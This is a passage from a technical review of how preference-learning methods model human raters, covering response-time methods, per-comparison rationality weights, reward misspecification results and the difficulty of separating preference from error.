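*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of response times. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those by the same annotator, ranks each group from fastest to slowest, and adds a dummy item with a reward gap of zero at the end. It then trains the reward model to reproduce these rankings, with larger reward gaps for faster comparisons. The probability of a ranking is the product of a series of Boltzmann choices, each of which picks the next item from those still unranked with probability proportional to exp(reward gap).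 For example, if a group contains one fast and one slow comparison, the observed ranking has a probability of 49% when the reward model assigns them gaps of 2 and 1, respectively, but only 22% when it assigns them gaps of 1 and 2. With one comparison per group, the method reduces to Bradley-Terry.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank needed 61–83% as much data to match a standard Bradley-Terry model. The advantage was smallest when a drift-diffusion model generated the times, because those times were the noisiest. A method that assumed an exact formula linking time to reward did worse than ignoring time, because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. More generally, a layered model of the rater can do harm if one detail is wrong.

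Kaufmann and colleagues then tried real annotation times from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers. The times didn't help, even though the researchers grouped comparisons by annotator and by text length, using eight length bands. They suggest the recorded times were misleading because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, score separate qualities and justify their choice.

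The same method did work when it ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed. The score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the method matched the final Bradley-Terry score with about 30% fewer pairs. Ranking by the annotators' stated preference strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41). However, measuring agreement requires several ratings per pair. Agreement may also reflect shared taste rather than preference strength, since Zhang and colleagues found that some MultiPref annotators strongly preferred opposite answers.

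### Raters who want different things

Two papers from May 2026 use response times to learn from raters whose preferences differ. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) want a reward model to adapt to a new person from a few examples of their choices, without further training. They prove that a one-layer transformer can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The transformer averages the examples and applies a fixed linear formula, but the average choice is a nonlinear function of the reward. Dividing choices by response times makes the relationship linear, so the formula works.

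Sun and colleagues overstate this result when they call it a fundamental limit of binary choices. If a person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the comparisons are varied enough, an ordinary logistic regression on those choices would recover the person's reward function. The proof establishes a limit of one architecture. In practice, though, a developer has only a few choices from each new person, and response times may make those choices more informative.

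The experiments support this more modest claim. In simulations, adding response times raised the accuracy of GPT-2, a small language model, from 69% to 88% on unfamiliar kinds of people, but lowered it from 93% to 91% on familiar kinds. The experiments also used real choices and response times from 42 people choosing between pairs of food lotteries. The table shows how often GPT-2 correctly predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on.

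| Examples from the new person | Choices only | Choices and times |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This is some of the best evidence that real response times can improve preference learning, though the food choices were much simpler than comparing two pages of text.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to estimate the average reward across a population of anonymous raters who may each contribute only one choice. A Bradley-Terry model can get this average wrong. Suppose 80% of raters prefer B by 1 unit and 20% prefer A by 6 units. A is better by 0.4 units on average, but raters choose it only 41% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry model fitted to their choices estimates that A is worse by 0.34.

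The solution is to weight each choice according to how long it took. If the developer knows the thresholds, exactly one smooth weighting makes a rater's weighted choices average to that rater's true gap, whatever that gap is. The weighted choices of a mixed population therefore average to the population's mean gap. With thresholds at ±1/2, a choice made at time 0.05 has a weight of 8, one at 0.1 a weight of 3, and one at 0.25 a weight of 0.3.

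Echenique and colleagues also show how to estimate an unknown threshold from the times, provided that all raters share it. They tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the average of the participants' individual preferences from an anonymous sample. With 5,000 choices, the estimated preference weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the target (1 means an identical direction), while the Bradley-Terry estimate levelled off at about 0.993. The improvement is small, partly because there were only two weights to estimate. The target came from Bradley-Terry fits to each person, so the test doesn't check whether times add information beyond a person's own choices.

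The steep weights make the method vulnerable to careless raters. Suppose two answers are equally good, but 5% of raters skim them and click on the longer one at time 0.05. With a weight of 8, these clicks give the longer answer an advantage of 0.4, compared with 0.1 in a Bradley-Terry fit. They would also distort the threshold estimate, which relies heavily on the fastest responses. If some raters are less cautious than others, the method will treat their speed as a sign of strong preferences and give them more influence over the average.

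Distraction has the opposite effect, because a rater who stops to answer a message will seem indifferent. Li and colleagues acknowledge that crowdworkers' attention varies, and suggest using eye tracking to filter out unreliable response times. Eye tracking would be expensive for text and would remove the main attraction of response times, their almost negligible recording cost.

### A language model that lowers β

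Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change β instead of adding a new signal. Other researchers have fitted a separate β for each type of feedback, but this method gives each comparison its own. A language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k · (θ − D))),

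where θ is the probability at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with D = 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, and a choice with D = 0.8 gets a β of 0.05.

When most raters choose the wrong answer, a Bradley-Terry fit with a single positive β always scores that answer higher, but a fit with different values of β for different choices can score the correct answer higher. Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for every choice, the fit scores the correct answer 1.1 below the biased one. With β = 0.05 for the three biased choices and 0.95 for the correct one, it scores the correct answer 2.5 above, because the model treats the biased choices as almost random and gives them little weight.

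The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to provoke 29 kinds of bias, such as anchoring, in which people rely too heavily on the first number they see. Each question had a correct answer and a biased one, and Horter and colleagues labelled the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The language model then answered 67.6% of new questions correctly with the adjusted β and 1.8% with β fixed at 1. It had scored 42.4% before this training.

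| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers, β = 1 | Correct answers, adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Other fixed values of β and random values did no better than β = 1. The training had no significant effect on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. On a second dataset of 205 questions, the adjusted β gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with about 10% for the baselines, but only 21 questions were available for testing.

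These effects are large, but the researchers assigned the labels themselves instead of collecting them from human raters. Every pair also contained one answer known to be correct and one known to be biased. Real comparisons are rarely so clear, and a rater may choose an answer partly from bias and partly for good reasons.

The improvement also depended on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge detected more than 85% of the time, the share of correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds where its accuracy was below 55%, close to guessing, the share rose by at most 1 point. Much of the information about which answer was correct therefore came from the judge, not from a better model of the rater. The baselines were fixed and random values of β, so the experiment doesn't show whether lowering β works better than deleting the suspicious comparisons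 or training directly on the judge's opinions.

Lowering β is also an odd way to describe bias, because it treats the choices as noisy when the method assumes they are wrong in a predictable direction. A model of the bias itself would estimate how far the bias shifted the choice and subtract that shift, preserving whatever else the choice revealed about the rater's values.

### What each method borrows

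The methods differ in how much cognitive science they use and in how far real human behaviour has put them to the test.

| Method | Taken from cognitive science | Kept from the Boltzmann model | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jasberg and Sizov | Noisy neurons and a Bayesian decoder | Nothing | Real repeated ratings of trailers |
| Li and colleagues | Drift-diffusion | Choice probabilities | Simulations fitted to real people |
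| Sawarni and colleagues | Drift-diffusion | Choice probabilities | None; simulated choices and times |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Faster choices mean stronger preferences | Bradley-Terry for single comparisons | Real times for text, which did not help |
| Sun and colleagues | Drift-diffusion | Choice probabilities | Real food choices and times |
| Echenique and colleagues | Drift-diffusion with a shared threshold | Choice probabilities for each rater | Real money choices and times |
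| Horter and colleagues | A catalogue of known biases | The formula, with β set for each comparison | None; simulated bias |

As Echenique and colleagues note, the drift-diffusion model can describe someone who does Bayesian updating as signals arrive and stops when waiting longer is no longer worthwhile. But in a full Bayesian account, a rater's prior can also pull less clear impressions further than clearer ones. The response-time methods leave out this effect, which is the part of the account that is hardest to reconcile with the Boltzmann formula. In these methods, the evidence drifts towards the better answer at a rate equal to the true reward gap.

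The Bayesian rater described earlier usually picks a worse short answer over a long one that is hard to check. If the evidence drifts according to the rater's own estimates, it favours the short answer. Response times would then measure more precisely how much better the short answer seemed to the rater, and a developer would become more confident in the wrong ranking. The judge in Horter and colleagues' method might catch the mistake, but only if it could check the long answer better than the rater did. Jasberg and Sizov's model includes both noisy impressions and a prior, but they fitted it separately to each person's ratings of each trailer, which required each person to rate the same trailer five times.

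## How much does a wrong model of the rater cost?

Getting only β wrong does little harm when there is plenty of data. Assuming the wrong kind of human error can do far more harm, because extra data then makes the developer more confident in a wrong reward function. Most research on this harm dates from 2021 to 2024 and comes from robotics. It usually studies people demonstrating a task rather than comparing two answers, so only part of it carries over to raters.

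### Why it is safer to guess β too low

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) makes a good case for keeping the Boltzmann model but measuring β instead of setting it to 1. Simulated people gave feedback on routes across a grid whose tiles had four colours, each worth a different reward. The researchers first gave each simulated person several known reward functions and found the β that best explained the feedback. They then used that β to infer an unknown reward function from five more pieces of feedback.

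When people were much noisier than the default β = 1 implies, the fitted β led to far better routes than the default and did about as well as the true β. When people were more consistent than β = 1 implies, the default did little harm.

Setting β too high can make a developer confident in the wrong answer. Suppose a developer sees an 80% chance that answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit, and a 20% chance that B is better by 1 unit. A really is better, but the rater is very noisy, with β = 0.2. The rater makes five independent choices, and three of them favour B. With a rater this noisy, most of the five choices would favour B about 41% of the time. If the developer uses the correct β, their confidence in A falls only from 80% to 77%. With β = 1 it falls to 60%, and with β = 5 to 3%. A developer who sets β too low for a consistent rater just needs more choices to become confident.

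The earlier point that β only sets the scale of reward applies when rewards can take any size. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong β then does no harm to the ordering of behaviours, provided data are unlimited. Neither condition held for Ghosal's team. They gave all reward functions the same overall size, so rescaling could not absorb a wrong β, and with five pieces of feedback the result still depended on the prior.

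### Can a fitted β stand in for a bias?

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, and some were too optimistic about what would happen next. Fitting β improved the inferred rewards for the first two biases but not for optimism.

In one test, people who gave demonstrations were both short-sighted and fixated on intense moments. The researchers scored the inferred reward functions by regret, where 0 means behaviour as good as under the true reward function and 1 means no better than random. Regret was 0.37 with β = 1, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of both biases. The uncertainties were about 0.1, so this test can't distinguish the last two results.

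Some of the improvement came from avoiding overconfidence. For short-sighted people, lowering the default β to 0.5 did nearly as well as using the fitted value, and raising it to 5 did worse. Fitting failed for optimism partly because the best β differed between reward functions, so a value measured on known rewards did not carry over to others. With strong optimism, no reward function in the Boltzmann model reproduced the behaviour well.

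Seven real people then did the same task with reward functions the researchers gave them. Demonstrating a route was hard, because the marker moved six times a second and kept sliding unless the person pressed a key. People could compare two routes easily, because they had no time limit and were given a count of the tiles in each colour. Fitting β improved what the system learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02). It helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but it made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), where people made few mistakes.

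The human evidence for fitting β is therefore weakest for the kind of feedback that raters give. But chatbot answers are much harder to compare than coloured routes, so β may matter more for them. A developer could measure β by asking raters to apply a written scoring rule to answers whose correct scores are known.

### When errors reveal more than perfect choices

A year earlier, in *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had reached a conclusion less favourable to the Boltzmann model. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality and found that seven could make a person's behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour, if the observer modelled the irrationality correctly.

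Their simplest proof uses a choice between two answers, where A is better than B by 1, 2 or 3 units. A perfect rater always picks A, so an observer can't learn the size of the gap from the rater's choices. A Boltzmann rater with β = 1 picks A 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the three cases apart.

A bias can also make behavior more informative about the reward. In a driving simulation, a driver had to merge between two cars, and the driver's reward gave speed one of four weights. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights. A driver who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if the weight on speed was high enough. Chan and colleagues measured how well an observer could infer the reward using log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward. Giving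 all four possibilities equal probability scores 1.39. The observer scored 1.38 with the far-sighted driver and 0.69 with the short-sighted one, which is equivalent to narrowing the four possibilities to two.

The benefit disappears if the observer has the wrong model. When the researchers treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, the result could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A Boltzmann observer concludes that the two rewards are almost equal.

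Part of this harm probably came from the high β. Log loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and Ghosal's later results suggest that a lower, fitted β would have avoided some of them. But fitting β can't recover the extra information in a bias, because that information is in the direction of the errors as well as their number.

Chan and colleagues also found that the observer often did better assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength than assuming the Boltzmann model. The Bayesian rater described earlier illustrates how this could apply to raters. That rater picked a long, hard-to-check answer only 24% of the time, although it was better by 1 unit. Suppose a developer knows everything about the short answer, and everything about the rater except how noisy their impression of the long answer is. The true standard deviation of that noise is 2. If the developer assumes 1.5,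 they infer that the long answer is better by 0.2 units. If they assume 3, they infer 3.5 units. Both estimates are far from the truth but put the answers in the right order, whereas the Boltzmann estimate was −1.15, which reverses the order. A developer who assumes a standard deviation of 1 still gets the order wrong.

### Reading the size of a reward from error rates

When an observer uses a rater's errors to estimate how much better one option is, the estimate depends on what the observer assumes about errors. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues examined this weakness in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). They studied raters who compare two short clips of behaviour. Developers usually model this comparison as a Boltzmann choice between the clips' summed rewards. If raters made no errors, their choices would show only which clip has the higher sum. Developers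 can therefore infer the relative sizes of the rewards only from the error rates, and the result depends on the shape they assume for the noise.

Suppose a robot can take a safe road or a shortcut that works 60% of the time and otherwise leaves it stuck. Raters prefer a clip of a successful shortcut to one of the safe road 95% of the time, and prefer the safe road to getting stuck 98% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, success is worth 2.9 more than the safe road and getting stuck is worth 3.9 less. The shortcut is worth taking, because 0.6 · 2.9 is more than 0.4 · 3.9. But if raters click at random on 3% of pairs, the same choices imply a gain of 3.3 and a loss of 5.3, and the shortcut is not worth taking, because 0.6 · 3.3 is less than 0.4 · 5.3.

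Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge the decisions in a clip and not its outcome. Their model keeps the logistic curve but replaces summed reward with regret, which they define as

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

where V*(s) is the value of acting as well as possible from situation s, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards. If the shortcut was the right decision, a clip in which the robot takes it and gets stuck has no regret, and a rater prefers it to the safe road. Even error-free choices then reveal whether the shortcut is worth taking.

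In a simulated delivery task, the regret model predicted real people's preferences better than the summed-reward model did, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. The two models make the same predictions when raters compare single chatbot answers to the same prompt, because regret then differs from reward only by a constant. The choice between them could matter when raters compare whole conversations or the work of AI agents, where a sensible decision can turn out badly.

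### How close does the model have to be?

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, found that it can go either way. They measured the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ p(a) · log(p(a) / q(a)),

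where p(a) is the real probability that the person chooses a and q(a) is the probability that the model predicts.

Their negative theorem concerns choices on a continuous scale. For any dataset and any ε > 0, there is a possible person whose behaviour differs from the model by D < ε in every situation, but whose inferred reward parameters are badly wrong. The theorem says the squared error is more than half of the largest squared distance between any two possible reward parameters. This bound is slightly too strong, because the squared error can't exceed a quarter of that squared distance if the inferred value is in the middle of its range. But the inferred parameters can still be badly wrong, and the error can be arbitrarily large if rewards can be.

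Suppose a person sets a slider between 0 and 1, and a developer tries to infer which end they prefer. The person prefers 0, but in an interval at the top of the scale that is only a trillionth wide, the probability density of their settings is a billion times what the developer's model predicts. They land there about once in a thousand settings, so D is only about 0.02. Because the density is highest there, a dataset containing only a setting of 1 counts as the most likely data this person could produce, yet the developer infers from it that they prefer 1. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that such a person is contrived. A rater who chooses between two answers also couldn't behave this way, because the choice has no continuous scale.

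Their positive theorem limits the damage. It assumes that the log-probability of each choice is strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, which means that it curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c > 0. Then, on average over datasets,

‖inferred θ − true θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

With unlimited data, the model's average loss at the true reward is at most D above its minimum. If the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least c, the reward that minimizes it can't be far from the true reward.

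Suppose θ is the gap between two answers and a developer assumes that it lies between −3 and 3. In the Bradley-Terry model, c is then 0.045. If the true gap is 1 but a tenth of the labels are swapped by accident, raters choose the better answer 68% of the time instead of 73%. D is then 0.005, the bound on the error is 0.48, and the actual error is 0.22. For the Bayesian rater who chooses the better answer only 24% of the time, D is 0.52, the bound is 4.8, and the actual error is 2.15, which is enough to reverse the order of the two answers. The guarantee also weakens quickly as preferences become stronger, because c falls to 0.0025 if gaps can be as large as 6.

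Not every sensible model satisfies the assumption. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between. But in their experiments, better models of the person consistently led to more accurate inferred rewards. Ten people played Lunar Lander and often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then moved their assumed model step by step from near-optimal play to the imitator. The error in the inferred landing site fell as the model improved. This was a favourable test because each step moved the model directly towards the truth, whereas a developer who adds one layer of noise to a model of raters may correct one error and introduce another.

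### Which departures leave the reward usable?

Skalse and Abate asked which departures from the Boltzmann model are harmless when data are unlimited. The answer depends on how the developer wants to use the reward.

If the developer only needs to know the best option in each situation, the Boltzmann model tolerates a wide range of people. They must sometimes choose every option, and they must choose the best one most often:

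the a that maximises P(a) = the a that maximises r(a).

For decisions with later consequences, long-run value replaces r. Suppose three answers A, B and C are worth 3, 2 and 0, and a rater chooses them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. A Boltzmann fit puts A first but wrongly scores C above B by 0.41. When the better answer is harder to check, the Bayesian rater fails even the lenient test of choosing the best answer most often.

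If the developer needs the correct order of all possible behaviours, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only about β, which may depend on the person's reward function as a whole but not on the particular options. This standard is strict because the behaviours include gambles. Values of 0, 1 and 2 rank three outcomes in the same order as values of 0, 1 and 3, but a coin flip between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one in the first case and better in the second. Even Thurstone's Gaussian noise fails this standard, although its curve is almost identical to the Boltzmann model's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates both results.

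A theorem that treats tiny and enormous errors alike has limited practical use, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured how far apart two reward functions are, using a metric that Skalse and colleagues introduced in 2023. The metric ignores differences that never affect behaviour, such as scale. The distance is 0 if two reward functions put all behaviours in the same order, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Skalse and Abate proved that the Boltzmann model keeps the error below ε if and only if the person behaves as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function within ε of the true one. This condition is hard to use because a developer would need to know the true reward to check it.

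Another of their theorems shows that, for any model in which choices change smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can correspond to a very large change in the inferred reward. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 0.01. At β = 1, a rater picks A 50.25% of the time. If B were better by 0.01, the rater would pick A 49.75% of the time, so half a percentage point separates two opposite rankings. Ranking the answers wrongly is harmless if the rater barely cares which one wins. But it would matter if the same percentages came from a gap of 1 and a very noisy rater with β = 0.01.

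This is why Skalse and Abate object to how Hong's team measured error. Gaps of 0.01 and −0.01 differ only slightly but rank the answers in opposite orders. Gaps of 1 and 100 produce the same ranking even though they are far apart. The objection is sound, but a developer who has to trade quality against other goals also needs to know how large the gaps are.

The two groups also seem to disagree about short-sighted people. Hong and colleagues' bound on the reward error grows in proportion to the error in the assumed discount rate, the weight a person gives the next step relative to the present one. Skalse and Abate prove that even a slightly wrong discount rate can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. Suppose a person with a discount rate of 0.90 gains 900 on entering a room and loses 1,000 on leaving it one step later. The visit is worth 900 − 0.90 · 1,000 = 0, so the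 person doesn't care whether they go in. A developer who assumes 0.91 calculates −10, and has to add 10 to the room's reward to explain the person's indifference. That error could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

The example depends on huge rewards that almost cancel out. Hong and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and assume that the data identify a single reward function, which helps to explain their milder result. Neither result is very informative about raters who compare two finished answers, because these raters have no later steps to discount.

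### Habits, and people who are still learning

The Boltzmann model draws a new error for every choice, but a rater with a bad habit makes the same error repeatedly. Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan tried to capture this in 2022 with the Boltzmann policy distribution. A policy is a rule for choosing in every situation, and their model applies the exponential formula once to the whole policy:

P(policy) ∝ exp(β · average reward the policy earns).

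The person then follows that policy throughout. Suppose raters judge answers either by accuracy, which earns 1 unit on average, or by length, which earns 0, and break their rule on 10% of pairs. At β = 1, the model starts with a 27% probability that a rater goes by length. If the rater twice prefers a long, inaccurate answer to a short, accurate one, that probability rises to 97%, and the model predicts that they will make the same choice again 87% of the time. A Boltzmann model with known rewards would keep the same prediction however often the rater repeated the mistake.

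Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. Using far less data, their model predicted people's actions about as well as models trained to imitate people. But the reward was known in that test. A developer who has to infer the reward can't be sure whether a rater who always picks long answers does so out of a bad habit or because they like long answers.

A different problem arises if people are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that recommends films to someone who is still exploring genres. It analyses two kinds of learner mathematically but does not test either on people.

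One kind of learner makes mistakes at first, but the average loss from them shrinks to zero over time. As in Chan's problem with perfect choices, an observer can learn such a learner's favourite option but generally not how much they like the others. For instance, someone who watches only thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally.

The other kind chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using an estimate of their own reward function that gradually approaches the truth. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows β can recover the whole reward function by applying the Boltzmann formula in reverse to the person's average choices. Suppose a viewer values thrillers 1 unit more than comedies, but after t films believes the difference is 1 − 1/√t. With β = 1, an observer would estimate a difference of about 0.81 after 100 films and 0.98 after 10,000. The viewer's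 early errors fade from the estimate, but slowly, and the proven bound is weak for options that the person rarely chooses. The proof also assumes that the person's estimates converge on the truth, which would not hold for the raters described earlier whose answers seem to have no stable preference behind them.

### Models trained on human choices

A developer could also learn the model of human error from data instead of choosing one from theory. Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues did this in 2025 with Centaur. They took a language model with 70 billion parameters and trained it further on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised cognitive models in almost every experiment.

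Centaur predicts what people choose, not what they value. To use it for reward inference, a developer would have to find the reward function that would lead Centaur to predict the observed choices. That is possible in a gambling experiment, where the instructions state the payoffs, but chatbot answers have no stated payoffs. A model could perfectly predict that raters will choose a confident wrong answer without revealing whether they value confidence or failed to notice the mistake.

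### When is a richer model worth it?

A richer model can remove a systematic error, but its estimates vary more from sample to sample, and it can be wrong in new ways. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that raters give accuracy only half its proper weight because it is hard to judge. They compare two answers that are equal except that one is more accurate by 1 unit. The Boltzmann model does not correct for the underweighting, so it estimates a gap of 0.5. A richer model divides this estimate by the weight it assumes raters give to accuracy. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated gap, using a standard large-sample approximation.

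| Comparisons | Boltzmann model | Richer model, correct weight of 0.5 | Richer model, wrong weight of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 1.93 |
| 100 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 1.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1.03 |

With 25 comparisons, the Boltzmann model does better than the correct richer model, because dividing by 0.5 doubles the random error as well as the estimate. With 1,000 comparisons, the correct richer model is almost four times as accurate. But if the developer assumes raters give accuracy a quarter of its proper weight when they give it half, the richer model is worse than the Boltzmann model at every sample size. The exact formula for response times made results worse in ResponseRank's experiments for the same reason.

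Large developers have enough comparisons to benefit from the richer model, so their main difficulty is finding the right weight. More comparisons of the same kind would not help them find it, because all three models fit the choices equally well. This is a simple case of a result Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018, that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's irrationality from their reward function.

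## Can noise, beliefs and preferences be told apart from choices?

An observer cannot separate preference from error using choices alone, and so has to add an assumption about people. One modest assumption is that a person's values stay the same when the options become easier to judge. If that holds, an experiment can often separate preference from error.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann proved the impossibility result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017; final version 2018). They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) equals that behaviour.

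Such a pair exists for every reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and still produce the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to a rater who picks the more accurate answer except when that answer is long.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | The rater wants nothing |
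| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the rater does, 0 for anything else | The rater never errs, and wanted the inaccurate answers |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the rater does, 0 for anything else | The rater wanted the opposite of every choice |

More data would not help, because the observer already knows the behaviour perfectly. Whatever a system does on the person's behalf, its shortfall under at least one reward function that fits the behaviour will be at least half the worst possible.

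### Why simplicity does not help

The three pairs look absurd, and scientists usually dismiss absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones, but that does not work here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Any pair that fits has to generate the behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than the behaviour. The three pairs add only a few lines to a program for the behaviour, so they are among the simplest pairs that fit.

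A realistic pair probably needs a longer program. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number changes how much people offer for goods, and this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the strength of hundreds of such biases. Armstrong and Mindermann support this part of the argument with examples and call it a conjecture.

They did prove that we cannot use simplicity to tell a realistic reward function from its opposite. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does −R paired with a planner that reverses the reward it receives and then plans as p would. This adds only two minus signs to the program. The proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, which seems reasonable.

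Their poker example shows how opposite goals, combined with different beliefs, can lead to the same choice. Alice has a very strong hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls his bet, which ends the hand. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. We could learn more by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if we assume that knowing them doesn't change what she wants.

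### What a few assumptions achieve

Armstrong and Mindermann left open the possibility of reward inference. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share some assumptions about reasonable behaviour. Even a weak assumption rules out a lot. For example, if raters usually pick the better of two answers that are easy to judge, they can't be indifferent to everything or want the opposite of what they choose.

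Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions help. They simulated twelve kinds of people moving around small grids to collect rewards. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, impatient, overconfident or underconfident, and half of the twelve also made random errors. A neural network had to learn how each kind of person planned as well as their rewards. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way on similar tasks, and they also either gave the network some tasks with known rewards or started it as a near-perfect planner.

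The table shows how much of the available reward a perfect planner would collect if it used the inferred rewards.

| Method | Average share of the available reward |
|---|---|
| Assume perfect planning | 67% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 80% |
| Learn the planner, with some known rewards | 90% |
| Learn the planner, starting near perfect | 86% |
| Learn the planner without either assumption | 3% |

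The last method was almost useless for finding the rewards but the best at predicting behaviour. When the researchers moved the walls of the grid, it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the network that started near perfect.

Shah and colleagues, who tested only simulated people, were pessimistic about learning biases from data. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planning formula recovered 98% of the reward and the networks only about 87%, a loss that the researchers thought outweighed the benefit of learning. Their appendix is more encouraging. Across all twelve kinds of simulated people, the network with known rewards averaged 90%, while the exact formula averaged 72% because it did very badly with some of those who made random errors.

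### Two raters with identical choices

A layered noise model has the same problem. Ana is the Bayesian rater who picked a better but harder answer only 24% of the time. That answer, the long one, is worth 2 to her, and the short one is worth 1. The noise in her impressions has a standard deviation of 2 for the long answer and 0.5 for the short one. Her prior has mean 0 and variance 1.

Ben has the same prior but sees both answers clearly, with a noise of 0.5 on each. The short answer is worth 1 to him and the long one only 0.5. He picks the long answer with probability

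Φ( (0.5 − 1) / (√2 · 0.5) ) = Φ(−0.71) = 24%.

Ana would benefit from a chatbot that gave her the long answer, but Ben would not. A developer cannot tell the two apart by their choices.

Comparing more answers doesn't help either. Suppose Ben values every short answer as much as Ana does and every long answer a quarter as much. If a long answer is worth v to Ana, her estimates of it average 0.2 · v, because she gives her impression a weight of 0.2. Ben gives his impression a weight of 0.8, so his estimates average 0.8 · v/4 = 0.2 · v. Both raters' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.4, so Ana and Ben choose with the same probabilities on every pair.

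Ana's double would be slightly different at other noise levels. For any rater who shrinks their impressions, we can imagine a second rater who takes impressions at face value. The second rater's true values equal the first rater's average estimates, and the second rater's noise equals the scatter of those estimates. Even response times would not distinguish the two if both raters deliberate using their estimates.

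To tell Ana from Ben, a developer has to change the noise. Suppose both raters get enough time, or a good enough checking tool, to bring the noise on the long answer down to 0.5. Ana now picks the long answer 92% of the time. Ben still picks it 24% of the time, because his noise was already 0.5, and that wouldn't change even if the tool halved his noise to 0.25. Ten comparisons with the tool would usually be enough to tell them apart, since Ana would pick the long answer about nine times and Ben two or three times.

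Testing a weaker tool takes many more comparisons. If the tool cuts Ana's noise only from 2 to 1.5, she picks the long answer 38% of the time instead of 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 165 comparisons with the tool and another 165 without it.

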